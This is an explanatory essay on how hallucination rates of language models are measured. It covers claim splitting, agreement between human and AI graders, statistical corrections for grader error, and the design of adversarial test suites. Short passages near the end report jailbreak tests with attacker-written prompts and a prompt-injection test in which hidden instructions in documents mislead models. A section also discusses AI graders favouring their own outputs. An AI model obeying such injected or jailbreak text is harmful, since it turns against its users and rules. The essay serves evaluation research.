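Splitting can produce claims that make no sense alone. FActScore's splitter turned part of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty into "His notable film credits include The Game", which leaves out the name needed to look up the credits. SAFE added a step that replaces pronouns, but *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that SAFE also produced claims like "Longwood House is a place", which are nearly always true and so lower the error rate. A splitter can also change a claim's meaning. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that if a splitter rewrites a false statement about Flaherty's birth as a true one, the error won't show up in the score. Such changes seem to be rare with recent models. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims from their own splitter and found one that misstated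 the original and 13 that needed more context. OpenAI instructs its grader to ignore an error that appears only in the rewritten claim, which prevents some false alarms but can't recover an error that the splitter has corrected.

The second step can remove too much. Song and colleagues found that SAFE's relevance check threw out checkable claims. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tells models to cite their sources and then checks only claims that come with a citation, so an uncited falsehood affects neither the numerator nor the denominator of the hallucination rate.

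To check a claim, SAFE reads only the short snippets that a search engine displays. It rejected one claim about particle physics because the snippets were too general, although the cited article discussed the point explicitly. Fan and colleagues' grader opens web pages and PDFs and can search up to five times for each claim, stopping when it judges that it has enough evidence. In about half of the cases where this grader was right about a source's content and SAFE was wrong, SAFE had read too little of the text.

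*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found in an error analysis that graders tended to wrongly pass claims with several parts when the evidence covered only some of them. Splitting claims more finely helps when each part has its own matching evidence and reliable labels, but can otherwise make the final verdict worse, according to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026).

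The final error rate also depends on how the graded claims are combined. If one response has one false claim out of two and another has none out of 18, averaging the two responses' error rates gives 25%, while pooling all their claims gives 5%. FActScore averages over responses.

The old pipelines are still in use. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore, and Fan and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that most work on open-ended answers still relied on SAFE. But checking claims one by one is slow. *VeriFastScore* (2025) calculates that Song and colleagues' VeriScore needs about 60 calls to models and search engines, and 100 seconds, to check a 14-sentence response. Newer graders therefore choose what to look up as they go. The one in *EAVer* (2026) groups related claims, searches only when it is uncertain, and keeps the evidence for later claims. *ElementCheck* (2026)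 points out that earlier studies mostly used these pipelines to rate models without testing the pipelines themselves. Its test set has 5,020 sentences with human verdicts.

### Claims that evidence neither confirms nor refutes

Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims from AI responses with up to ten search results each. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted nine, and were inconclusive for the other 135, usually because the claim was too vague or no result connected its parts.

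The error rate in this sample is 2.8% if only contradicted claims count as errors, and 45% if all claims without support do. Excluding the 135 inconclusive claims gives 4.9%. Song and colleagues merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into a single "unsupported" category, so a low score on VeriScore may mean that a model makes obscure claims rather than false ones. FActScore has the same ambiguity. When Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts, only 13 contradicted a specific sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven were facts that Wikipedia should have mentioned if they were true, and three were labelling mistakes.

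An auditor who has the insurer's whole policy can settle whether it contains an exclusion. A chatbot that answers from general knowledge is harder to grade, because a failed search may only mean that the evidence is offline. OpenAI's grader for public test questions may search three times per claim, then answer "unsure", which doesn't count as an error. Fan and colleagues' instructions for legal claims count a citation as a hallucination if it is too ambiguous to identify, but not if its page fails to load.

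The rules for grading unconfirmed claims affect published results. On HalluHard's research questions, 52.6% of the claims GPT-5.2 Thinking made with web search were hallucinations, whereas OpenAI reported at most 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking on LongFact and FActScore prompts. HalluHard's questions are much harder, which probably explains most of the gap, but its stricter treatment of unconfirmed claims widens the gap. Testers could avoid this ambiguity by reporting the shares of supported, contradicted and inconclusive claims separately.

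### Experts, crowd workers and AI graders

Expert verdicts are the usual standard for judging other graders, but experts working alone can do badly. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on the specialists' own subjects. The researchers hid some claims whose answers they already knew among the rest, and the specialists got only 60.8% of these right. Four in five of the hidden claims contained a planted error. If the score depended only on telling supported claims from unsupported ones, rejecting every hidden claim would have scored 80%, and the specialists must have missed between about a quarter and a half of the planted errors.

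The same specialists did much better when they reviewed verdicts and evidence from AI graders, reaching 90.9% accuracy on the hidden claims after four rounds. Some of the improvement may come from spending more time on the claims, but the result is still a good reason to have software collect the evidence and an expert assess it. The risk is that the expert will anchor on a confident but false explanation. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) reports that when human labels and AI graders conflicted over hallucinations, adjudicators mostly sided with the AI, and that seeing its reasons may have influenced them. Hidden claims with known answers, like those Huang and colleagues used, can show whether adjudicators are right to side with the AI.

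Crowd workers are cheaper and do well when the answers are easy to look up. Min and colleagues hired freelancers at $15 to $25 an hour to check biographies against Wikipedia. When two freelancers labelled the same facts, they agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on the system that wrote the biography. Asking workers whether an AI grader's explanation looks right is less informative. In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026), workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk approved 90% to 95% of the explanations, but human and AI severity scores on 50 pairs of responses had correlations of only 0.60 for unsupported content and 0.79 for contradictions.

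AI graders now come close to people on many tasks. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates check some 120 claims, which took them about ten hours. The two agreed with each other on 92.5% of verdicts about whether a source supported a claim. The new grader agreed with their consensus on 87.9%, OpenAI's model with web search on 84.9%, and SAFE on 81.8%. Every grader scored 94% or more on whether the cited work existed. Many of the disagreements were about strictness. For example, the new grader rejected a real article because the citation gave its last page as 644 instead of 645.

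### Agreement, kappa and accuracy

Raw agreement, the share of cases on which two graders give the same verdict, can be misleadingly high when errors are rare. Suppose two auditors review the same 1,000 letters and each faults 20, with no letter in common. They agree on the other 960 letters, or 96%, but on none of the letters that either one faulted.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

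*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each auditor had handed out the same number of verdicts at random. Here *p*ₑ = 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.9608, so *κ* is about −0.02, no better than chance. If ten of the 20 letters were the same, raw agreement would rise only to 98%, but *κ* would be 0.49. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

In *ClinHallu* (2026), a benchmark of medical reasoning, two evaluators with medical backgrounds agreed on whether answers were correct 96.2% of the time (*κ* = 0.919). The AI grader agreed with them 94.0% of the time on average (*κ* = 0.872). In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), the AI grader agreed with two annotators about hallucinations (*κ* = 0.80 and 0.86) at least as closely as the annotators agreed with each other (*κ* = 0.79).

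Kappa measures agreement between auditors, not accuracy. If both auditors use last year's policy wording, they will pass the same outdated quotation and agree perfectly. Huang and colleagues make this objection to benchmarks that treat agreement between experts as proof of correct labels. Kappa can also be low when one auditor is always right, if the other is careless.

Kappa also changes with the share of errors in the sample. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares GPT-5 mini's verdicts with human labels on 1,853 answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

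| | Humans: incorrect | Humans: correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini: incorrect | 869 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini: correct | 4 | 897 |

If the human labels are correct, the grader caught 869 of 873 real errors, a sensitivity of 99.5%, and passed 897 of 980 sound answers, a specificity of 91.5%. Raw agreement is 95.3%, and *κ* is 0.91. These figures are excellent, but nearly half the answers in the sample were wrong. If only 1% were wrong and the grader kept the same sensitivity and specificity, *κ* would fall to 0.18, and about eight in nine of its flags would be false alarms.

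### OpenAI's 75% figure

Few companies publish even how often people agree with the graders behind their hallucination rates. OpenAI did for GPT-5, reporting that people agreed with 75% of its web-enabled grader's verdicts. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

That is plausible, given how many errors the specialists in Huang and colleagues' study missed. But if OpenAI's own staff saw the grader's evidence when they inspected the disagreements, it may have swayed them. People also assessed only the claims that the grader had extracted, so the check couldn't reveal errors in claims the grader had missed.

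The grader's 75% agreement with people is hard to reconcile with the published error rates. The grader faulted 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims, or about 45 in a random sample of 1,000. People would have disagreed with it on 250 of the 1,000, so at least 205 of the disagreements would have to be claims that people faulted and the grader passed, which is the opposite of what OpenAI describes. Even for GPT-4o, with a rate of 12.9%, nearly half the disagreements would have to be of this kind. Perhaps OpenAI chose a sample with many faulted claims, or counted "unsure" as a separate verdict. OpenAI's system card doesn't explain this or give the grader's sensitivity or specificity, so readers can't use the 75% to correct the 4.5%.

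### Do AI graders favour related models?

An AI grader might be lenient towards text written by the same model or a closely related one. Several experiments since 2024 have found that models asked to choose between two answers tend to prefer their own. The simplest explanation for some of these results is that the model wrote the better answer, so later experiments counted only cases in which it had written the worse one.

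Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this still isn't a fair test, because a model that got a question wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. They therefore replaced the grader's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and counted only the difference in its votes as self-preference. On one reading test, Llama 3.1 8B had appeared to favour its own worse answers 33.5% of the time, but it chose them 7.6 percentage points less often than the other model's wrong answers. On another set, Gemma 2 9B had appeared to favour its own worse answers 43.5% of the time, and it chose them 22.9 points more often than the other model's. The paper is inconsistent about what its headline figure of 89.6% measures, but its abstract and introduction both report that roughly half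 of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found similar results in newer models. GPT-5.5 gave its own texts an average score of 5.78 and others' texts 4.92, while Grok 4.3 scored its own texts lower than others'. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the experimenters controlled for other differences. But labels naming the author did bias graders, in both directions, so hiding the author's name is sensible.

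Three tests closer to hallucination grading found no favouritism. In *AgentHallu* (2026), GPT-5's scores matched human scores about as closely for its own explanations as for other models'. In the study with the kappas of 0.80 and 0.86, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agreed with people about equally often on its own outputs and on GPT-5 nano's, but this check used only 150 examples and could easily miss a small bias. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a grader's net error was −0.041 on titles recommended by a model from the same company and −0.039 on those from other models.

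A related grader may also make the same factual errors as the writer, even if it shows no favouritism. Min and colleagues tested ChatGPT as a grader of biographies, with and without passages from Wikipedia. The table shows the share of facts it judged to be supported.

| Writer | Human graders | ChatGPT from memory | ChatGPT with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
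| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 90.1% | 65.1% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 74.8% | 72.3% |

When ChatGPT graded biographies from memory, it greatly overrated the accuracy of its own and those of InstructGPT, another OpenAI model, but not PerplexityAI's. Beliefs shared by the grader and the writer may not fully explain this, because a grader that accepts too many claims would also overrate the less accurate writers. Giving ChatGPT access to Wikipedia removed most of the error.

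A second AI model that reviews the first one's verdicts should probably come from a different company. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested graders with misleading cues, such as a false claim that an expert endorsed one answer. Adding a reviewer from the same model family raised accuracy on that cue from 66.5% to 74.0%, but a reviewer from another family did better on three of the four kinds of cue.

### False alarms at a true rate of 1%

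Suppose hallucinations occur in 1% of the insurer's letters, and an AI grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. In 10,000 letters, it produces these results:

| | Hallucination | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Passed | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The grader flags 5.85% of the letters, nearly six times the true rate, and only 90 of its 585 flags, about 15%, are correct. The other 495 are false alarms from the 9,900 sound letters, so improving specificity would help far more than improving sensitivity. Even if the grader caught all 100 hallucinations, it would flag 5.95% of the letters.

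In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI warns that its automatic labels for disallowed content may have limited precision (the share of flags that are correct), "especially for low prevalence behaviors". It forecasts that the grader would label about 8.6 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.6 Sol as violating its harassment policy. If the grader wrongly flagged one compliant response in 20,000, about five of those 8.6 would be false alarms.

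### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the insurer knows how often its grader errs, it can work backwards from the flags to the true rate. Let *θ* be the true rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. The flags consist of the hallucinations the grader catches and the sound letters it wrongly faults:

observed rate = *Se* × *θ* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *θ*).

Solving for *θ* gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to AI graders:

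*θ* = (observed rate + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

With the insurer's figures, this is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085/0.85 = 1%, which is the true rate.

But if the insurer's estimate of the specificity is one percentage point too low, at 94%, the same calculation gives −0.0015/0.84, or about −0.2%, which is impossible. If the estimate is one point too high, at 96%, the result is 2.2%, more than double the true rate. Suppose the insurer estimated the 95% from 200 sound letters, ten of which the grader wrongly flagged. The 95% interval for the specificity then runs from about 91% to 97%, and the corrected rate could be anything from below zero to 3.6%. Estimating the specificity to within a quarter of a percentage point would take about 29,000 human labels. With that many labels from a random sample, the insurer could estimate the hallucination rate directly and wouldn't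 need the AI grader.

Corrected estimates are sometimes negative in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* measured how often models recommended items that weren't in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, it estimated specificity from three labelled titles, and three of the four corrected rates were negative, so it kept the uncorrected rates as its main result. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar. It had a better basis for correction, with a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94, and its intervals included the uncertainty in both. It set negative estimates to zero, which is reasonable for a single figure but would make an average of many such estimates too high.

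The correction fails when a grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI grader for customer transactions in a live system that caught only about a fifth of known defect patterns. In one batch it flagged nothing, although people confirmed 23 defects, and the formula returned zero or less. The correction also fails when a grader flags sound and faulty cases equally often, because the formula's denominator is then zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore requires the grader to do better than random guessing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that when the grader is only slightly better than that, the correction can be computed but is very unstable.

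The formula also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in the new records as in those used to measure them. If so, a tester could measure a grader once and then use it on many models, but in the table of biographies, a grader's error varied with the model being graded. Even with Wikipedia, ChatGPT as a grader was off by 6.8 percentage points on its own biographies and 0.8 on PerplexityAI's. Another of Min and colleagues' graders was worse at judging individual facts, but its mistakes in the two directions nearly cancelled out on ChatGPT's biographies, leaving an error of 0.4 points. On PerplexityAI's, it was off by 9.9 points. A tester who corrected both systems' scores by the same amount would distort the comparison between them.

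The insurer can deal with false alarms more simply by having people read all 585 flagged letters. If they judge correctly, they find the 90 real hallucinations, and the grader's specificity no longer matters. They then read a random 500 of the letters that the grader passed. If all 500 are sound, the rule of three limits the misses to about 0.6% of the passed letters, so the overall rate lies between 0.9% and roughly 1.5%.

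### Many AI labels and a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't require the insurer to know the grader's sensitivity or specificity. The AI grader labels every record, people label a random sample of them, and the estimate is

human rate in the sample + *λ* × (AI rate in all records − AI rate in the sample).

Suppose the grader flags 5.85% of 100,000 letters. In a random sample of 1,000, people find 12 hallucinations (1.2%), and the grader flags 62 letters (6.2%). The sample has a higher share of flagged letters than the full set, so it probably also has slightly too many hallucinations. The original method sets *λ* to 1 and gives 1.2% + 5.85% − 6.2% = 0.85%. A later version, PPI++, sets *λ* to minimise the estimate's uncertainty. With this grader, the best *λ* is about 0.15, and the estimate is 1.15%.

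With a poor grader, the original method is worse than using no AI labels. The table gives approximate standard errors, in percentage points, for a true rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 90%, and the same 1,000 human and 100,000 AI labels.

| Method | Specificity 95% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Prediction-powered, *λ* = 1 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
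| Prediction-powered, best *λ* | 0.29 | 0.14 |

If the grader's specificity is 95%, the 100,000 AI labels are worth only about 150 extra human labels, even with the best *λ*. At 99.9%, they are worth several thousand. The insurer should therefore measure how often its grader raises false alarms before paying for 100,000 labels.

The main condition is that people label a random sample of records. If they label only complaints, the insurer can't reliably estimate the grader's errors on other letters. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications to AI evaluation assume the selection doesn't depend on earlier results, although some newer methods relax this. The grader, its prompt and its evidence must also be the same for the sample as for the other records, and nobody should have tuned the grader on the sample. Because the method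 corrects the AI labels towards the human ones, any mistakes that people make remain in the estimate.

Small samples also need caution. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) tried the method on model rankings for three benchmarks, using human labels for 5% of the data. The intervals contained the true value 89% to 95% of the time. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 matched people's preferences between chatbot answers only 68% of the time, and proposes using AI labels only for comparisons where they are likely to agree with people.

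Prediction-powered inference needs a new random sample of human labels for every group of records it covers, whereas a Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse old measurements of the grader. Prediction-powered inference fits the insurer's monthly audit well because people already read a random sample for it. A tester who compares 40 models using a single measurement of the grader should at least check a few dozen verdicts for each model to see whether the grader's errors differ between models.

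## How adversarial test suites are built

Builders of adversarial test suites look for hard questions, since a question that every system answers correctly can't show which one is better. They collect questions that earlier models got wrong, ask about things that don't exist, reword a question until a model answers it incorrectly, or reuse conversations in which a user reported an error. The choice of method affects the measured failure rate and sometimes which model looks worst.

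### Questions that earlier models got wrong

For TruthfulQA, published in 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans wrote questions that people might answer by repeating a misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. They tried the questions on GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, and discarded most of those it answered correctly, which left 437. They then added 380 similar questions without testing them on the model first. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the 817 questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, perhaps because they had learned the misconceptions more thoroughly.

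The suite has become a less reliable test. Its questions and answers have been on the web for five years, and developers collect training text from the web, so models may have been trained on them. In January 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that a few simple rules, applied without reading the question, could pick the right option in the multiple-choice version almost 80% of the time. That month, the suite's creators released a new version with two options per question to remove such clues.

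OpenAI built SimpleQA in 2024 from 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that shouldn't change over time. The question writers saw four responses to each question, mostly from versions of GPT-4, and could keep it only if at least one response was wrong. A second person then answered each question independently, and OpenAI dropped the question if the two people's answers differed. GPT-4o got 38% of the final set right.

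Even with this filter, SimpleQA can include questions that GPT-4 usually answered correctly. If a model gets a question wrong one time in five, at random, there is a 59% chance that at least one of four responses will be wrong, so the question would pass.

By 2025, systems that could search the web were answering 90% or more of SimpleQA correctly, so it now mainly tests how well a model answers without searching. Researchers at Google found wrong answers, near-duplicates and an uneven spread of topics in the benchmark, and published a cleaned set of 1,000 questions, SimpleQA Verified.

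### Terms that do not exist

A builder can avoid hunting for facts that models don't know by asking about things that nobody could know. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, describe a suite of 62,411 invented terms and names, on which they tested 23 models, most of them on selected parts. One item goes through these steps:

1. A program takes a real term, "nuclear chemistry".
2. It blends parts of two other real words, "enteric" and "macromolecule", into "entermolecule", and puts this in place of "nuclear".
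3. It searches a collection of 3.4 billion documents for "entermolecule chemistry", with four patterns of capital letters, and discards the term if any document contains it.
4. It puts the term into several questions. Some ask whether the term exists, while others, such as "What does 'entermolecule chemistry' mean?", take that for granted.
5. The tested model responds in its own words, and a grader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, decides whether the response abstains.
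6. Every response that doesn't abstain counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of such responses.

Suppose a model denies that the term exists when asked directly, but explains its meaning, its origin and who introduced it when asked three other questions. Its hallucination rate for this term is 3 out of 4, or 75%. Jung and Gonen ran six small models on the whole suite. The average rate was 16.2% for questions about whether a term exists and 33.4% for questions about its meaning. A suite that asked only whether terms exist would therefore have reported about half the hallucination rate of one that asked only about their meaning.

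The rates also varied between models, from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. Larger models and those trained to reason at length often did worse than small general-purpose ones.

The main advantage of this design is that the grader doesn't have to know or look up any facts. When four people graded 120 responses, Gemini agreed with the others at least as often as any one of the four did. But counting any information about an invented term as a hallucination can be too strict. One invented term is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, so a doctor might reasonably take the phrase to mean skin inflammation caused by the drug. A model that did the same would count as hallucinating. A phrase's absence from 3.4 billion documents is good evidence that people don't use it, but weaker evidence that it has no sensible meaning.

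A model that denied the existence of everything would get a perfect score on questions about invented concepts. Jung and Gonen therefore also asked about real concepts, and found that models that often abstained on invented ones tended to abstain relatively often on real ones too. Llama's 7.3% may partly reflect a general reluctance to answer, so a buyer should look at both results.

### Searching for a bad wording

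*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* starts with questions a model should be able to answer because the prompt includes the relevant documents. A program then changes only the wording of the question. In one version, an attacking model proposes a rewording and the tested model responds. One grader checks the response for five signs of hallucination, and another checks whether the reworded question still means the same thing. The attacking model uses both results to try another rewording.

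Two questions count as equivalent if each implies the other. "Does my policy cover slow leaks?" is equivalent to "Are slow leaks something my policy covers?" but not to "Why doesn't my policy cover slow leaks?", which assumes the answer is no. Across ten models and three datasets, equivalent rewordings made responses less faithful to the documents, by up to 50% for GPT-5-mini.

That figure describes a worst case. Suppose each wording of a question has a 2% chance of causing a hallucination, independently of the others. A search through 50 wordings will then find at least one that causes a hallucination 64% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Customers using the insurer's assistant don't search for the worst wording, so on these figures they would see a rate of 2%. The search still helps the engineers, because it gives them a wording that fails and a nearly identical one that works.

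Two of the search methods look for wordings that make the reply "Unable to answer" more likely. This reply is a failure when the documents contain the answer, but it is closer to an unnecessary abstention than to an invented fact. The insurer should count unnecessary abstentions and invented facts separately.

### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI takes conversations in which ChatGPT users reported a factual error, removes personal details and has a new model respond. OpenAI then checks whether the response contains any factual error, and whether it repeats the one the user flagged. Suppose a customer had flagged the insurer's letter about slow leaks. If a new version of the assistant leaves out the invented exclusion but gets the claim amount wrong, it fails the first check but passes the second.

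The results for GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card, and those for the GPT-6 models come from its GPT-6 Astra card, including an appendix added in late September 2026.

| New model | Compared with | Responses with any error | Repeats of the flagged error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | Slightly fewer | Significantly fewer |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer | Significantly fewer |
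| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | Substantially fewer | Fewer |

The GPT-6 models improved most at their fastest settings, where they do little reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) still used the test in October.

In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations "are expected to be much higher than the true error rates in production". OpenAI uses hard prompts anyway because they give a sensitive signal of progress over time, according to the August card for GPT-5.6.

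Comparisons between models also need care. The blogger thezvi points out in *GPT 5.5* that testing on an older model's failures should in theory give any new model a small edge. GPT-5.5's claims improved by 23% over GPT-5.4's, but the share of responses with an error fell by only 3%. OpenAI's explanation, which he quotes, is that the new model made more claims per response.

GPT-5.6 Sol repeated far fewer of the flagged errors but made only slightly fewer errors overall. This would be expected if a new model avoids its predecessors' particular mistakes but makes others. It could also mean that OpenAI had trained the model on similar complaints. Like complaints, the test includes only errors that users noticed.

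### Equally good models with scores of 100% and 30%

A model can have a large advantage when it is tested on questions that another model got wrong. Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions and each gets 100 wrong, including 30 that both get wrong.

| Suite | Questions | A wrong | B wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| A's failures | 100 | 100% | 30% |
| B's failures | 100 | 30% | 100% |
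| Failures of either model | 170 | 59% | 59% |

Suppose models A and B each get 100 questions wrong from the same pool, and 30 of those questions are the same. The models are equally accurate on the pool, but on a suite made of A's failures, A gets every question wrong and B gets 30% wrong. The suite leaves out the 70 questions that only B gets wrong. If B is A's successor, its developer could announce a 70% reduction in errors, and could repeat that claim every year without making any progress by building a new suite from each model's failures.

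OpenAI tested its models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety rules. Attacking models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. On the prompts about high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol refused to give unsafe help 5.8% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of the time. OpenAI notes that the older models' low scores are expected because of how it chose the prompts. Astra is probably much harder to jailbreak, but 5.8% is a poor baseline for measuring the difference.

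The 100% in the table is right only if A fails the same questions every time, which real models don't. Suppose A has a 50% chance of failing each of 100 hard questions and a 1% chance of failing each of the other 900. In one run, it will fail about 59 questions. If the builder runs A again on those 59, it will fail about 25 of them, or 43%, even though A hasn't changed.

The builder should therefore compare B with A's second run. If B has trouble with the same 100 questions, it will also fail about 43% of the suite, and the comparison is fair. If B has trouble with 100 different questions, it will fail only about 2%, even though it is no better than A overall. Rerunning A removes the bias due to bad luck, but not the bias due to A's own weak spots.

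### Several source models, fresh questions and held-out sets

Combining the failures of A and B gives both models the same failure rate in the table, 59%. But suppose a third model, C, also gets 100 of the 1,000 questions wrong. It shares 30 failures with A and 30 with B, including 10 that all three get wrong. C will fail 50 of the 170 combined questions, or 29%, and appear to fail half as often as A or B. A suite built from several models' failures is fair only for comparing those models with each other.

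Another option is to leave the source model out of the ranking. On A's failures, B and C both score 30%. Leaving A out works less well if A's developer also made one of them, because related models may share more mistakes.

The cleanest remedy is to write fresh questions and keep them whether or not any model fails. PhantomBench comes close, since its software selects terms that are absent from a collection of documents, regardless of how models respond. However, many fresh questions will be easy. A builder can compromise by using A's failures to find hard subjects, such as fare rules that changed recently, and then writing new questions about them. The suite will still focus on subjects where A is weak, but it won't reuse the questions A missed only by chance.

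A held-out set is a part of the suite that developers don't use in training. For the jailbreak test, half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Results on that half show whether Astra learned to resist more than the attacks it trained on. The older models are still at a disadvantage, because both halves consist of prompts written to defeat them.

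### 202 questions for legal research tools

For their study of legal research tools, which appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in a journal in 2025, Varun Magesh and colleagues put together 202 questions, selecting them by type rather than by any model's failures. Eighty concerned general legal research, 70 concerned law that differs between courts or had changed recently, and 30 asked for simple facts. The other 22 rested on a false premise. For example, one asked why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, although she had joined the majority. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their plan before they collected results, which makes it harder to drop inconvenient questions or change the definition of an error afterwards.

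Magesh and colleagues counted a response as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, and GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, on 43%. Some vendors had advertised their tools as free of hallucinated citations.

Lexis+ AI and Practical Law both had a hallucination rate of 17%, but Lexis+ AI was more useful. It answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Practical Law gave incomplete responses to more than 60%. More than two in five of the responses that Practical Law completed were hallucinations.

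With 202 questions, the 95% intervals are about 12% to 23% for Lexis+ AI and 27% to 40% for Westlaw, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between them. But these intervals apply only to a similar mix of questions, and lawyers may ask questions with a false premise less often.

Later measurements cover other products or other tasks. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI compared three legal research products and ChatGPT on about 200 questions. The four scored between 74% and 78% overall, compared with 69% for lawyers working without AI. Neither Lexis nor Westlaw was among them, and the score combined accuracy with other qualities, such as the choice of sources. Liu and colleagues' rate of 6.57% for GPT-5.1 is a share of citations in drafted documents. We can't tell from these results how much the 17% and 33% rates have changed, because that would require putting the same questions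 to the current versions of the same tools.

### Wrong answer keys

A suite can mark a correct response as wrong because its answer key is mistaken. OpenAI had a third person answer 1,000 of the SimpleQA questions and estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the suite had faulty answers or questions. These faults made little difference when GPT-4o was getting about 61% wrong, but for a system that gets 5% wrong, they could account for more than half of its errors.

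Building a test suite from questions a model appears to get wrong can increase the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key, and a model answers those 30 correctly but gets 10% of the other 970 wrong. It is marked wrong on 127 questions, of which 97 are real errors and 30 are correct answers. In a suite made of those 127 questions, 24% have a wrong key, up from 3% in the original set.

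Scoring rules can be wrong too. In a test of hateful content, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868, down from 0.943 for its predecessor. OpenAI investigated and found that the score was due to requests to translate text with disallowed content. Its policies permit translating such text.

Builders can check the answer key for every question that the best models fail, but a reviewer who sees several models agree on a different answer may be too quick to change the key. To prevent this, someone should first answer the question using only the sources. Deleting every disputed question would be quicker, but it would also remove some of the hardest valid questions.

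### Leakage into training data

If a model has seen a suite's questions and answers in training, its score partly measures memorization. OpenAI suspects this happened with ExploitBench, a public test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7% on it, but 5.5% on an internal version made from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Memorization probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the public test seems to give credit for partial progress and the newer flaws may be harder to exploit.

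A better check uses new questions of the same difficulty. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI wrote over 1,000 school arithmetic problems to match a popular public set. Some models were up to 8% less accurate on the new problems, but the leading models did about equally well on both sets. Leakage can therefore occur without adding much to a good model's score.

PhantomBench has an unusual form of the problem, because once its terms are on the web, a future model can learn from the list that "entermolecule chemistry" is invented and abstain on that term without becoming more careful about others. Jung and Gonen's answer is to generate new terms with the same software. This takes little work for invented words, but a lawyer has to write and check each new question about case law.

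### Saturation

A suite is saturated when the leading models do so well that it no longer separates them. OpenAI had a test of prompt injection, in which a document or message contains hidden instructions meant to mislead the model. On the part covering connected apps, GPT-5.1 Thinking resisted 64.9% of the attacks, GPT-5.2 Thinking resisted 97.1%, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them. OpenAI dropped the test with GPT-6 Astra.

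A test can also saturate below 100%. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of medical conversations, and on its Consensus version every main model from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra scored between 94.4 and 96.3, with no clear trend. On HealthBench Professional, a newer test, scores rose from 46.2 to 64.7 over the same period. OpenAI thinks the Consensus version is close to a noise ceiling, where the remaining differences come mostly from flaws in the test and random variation.

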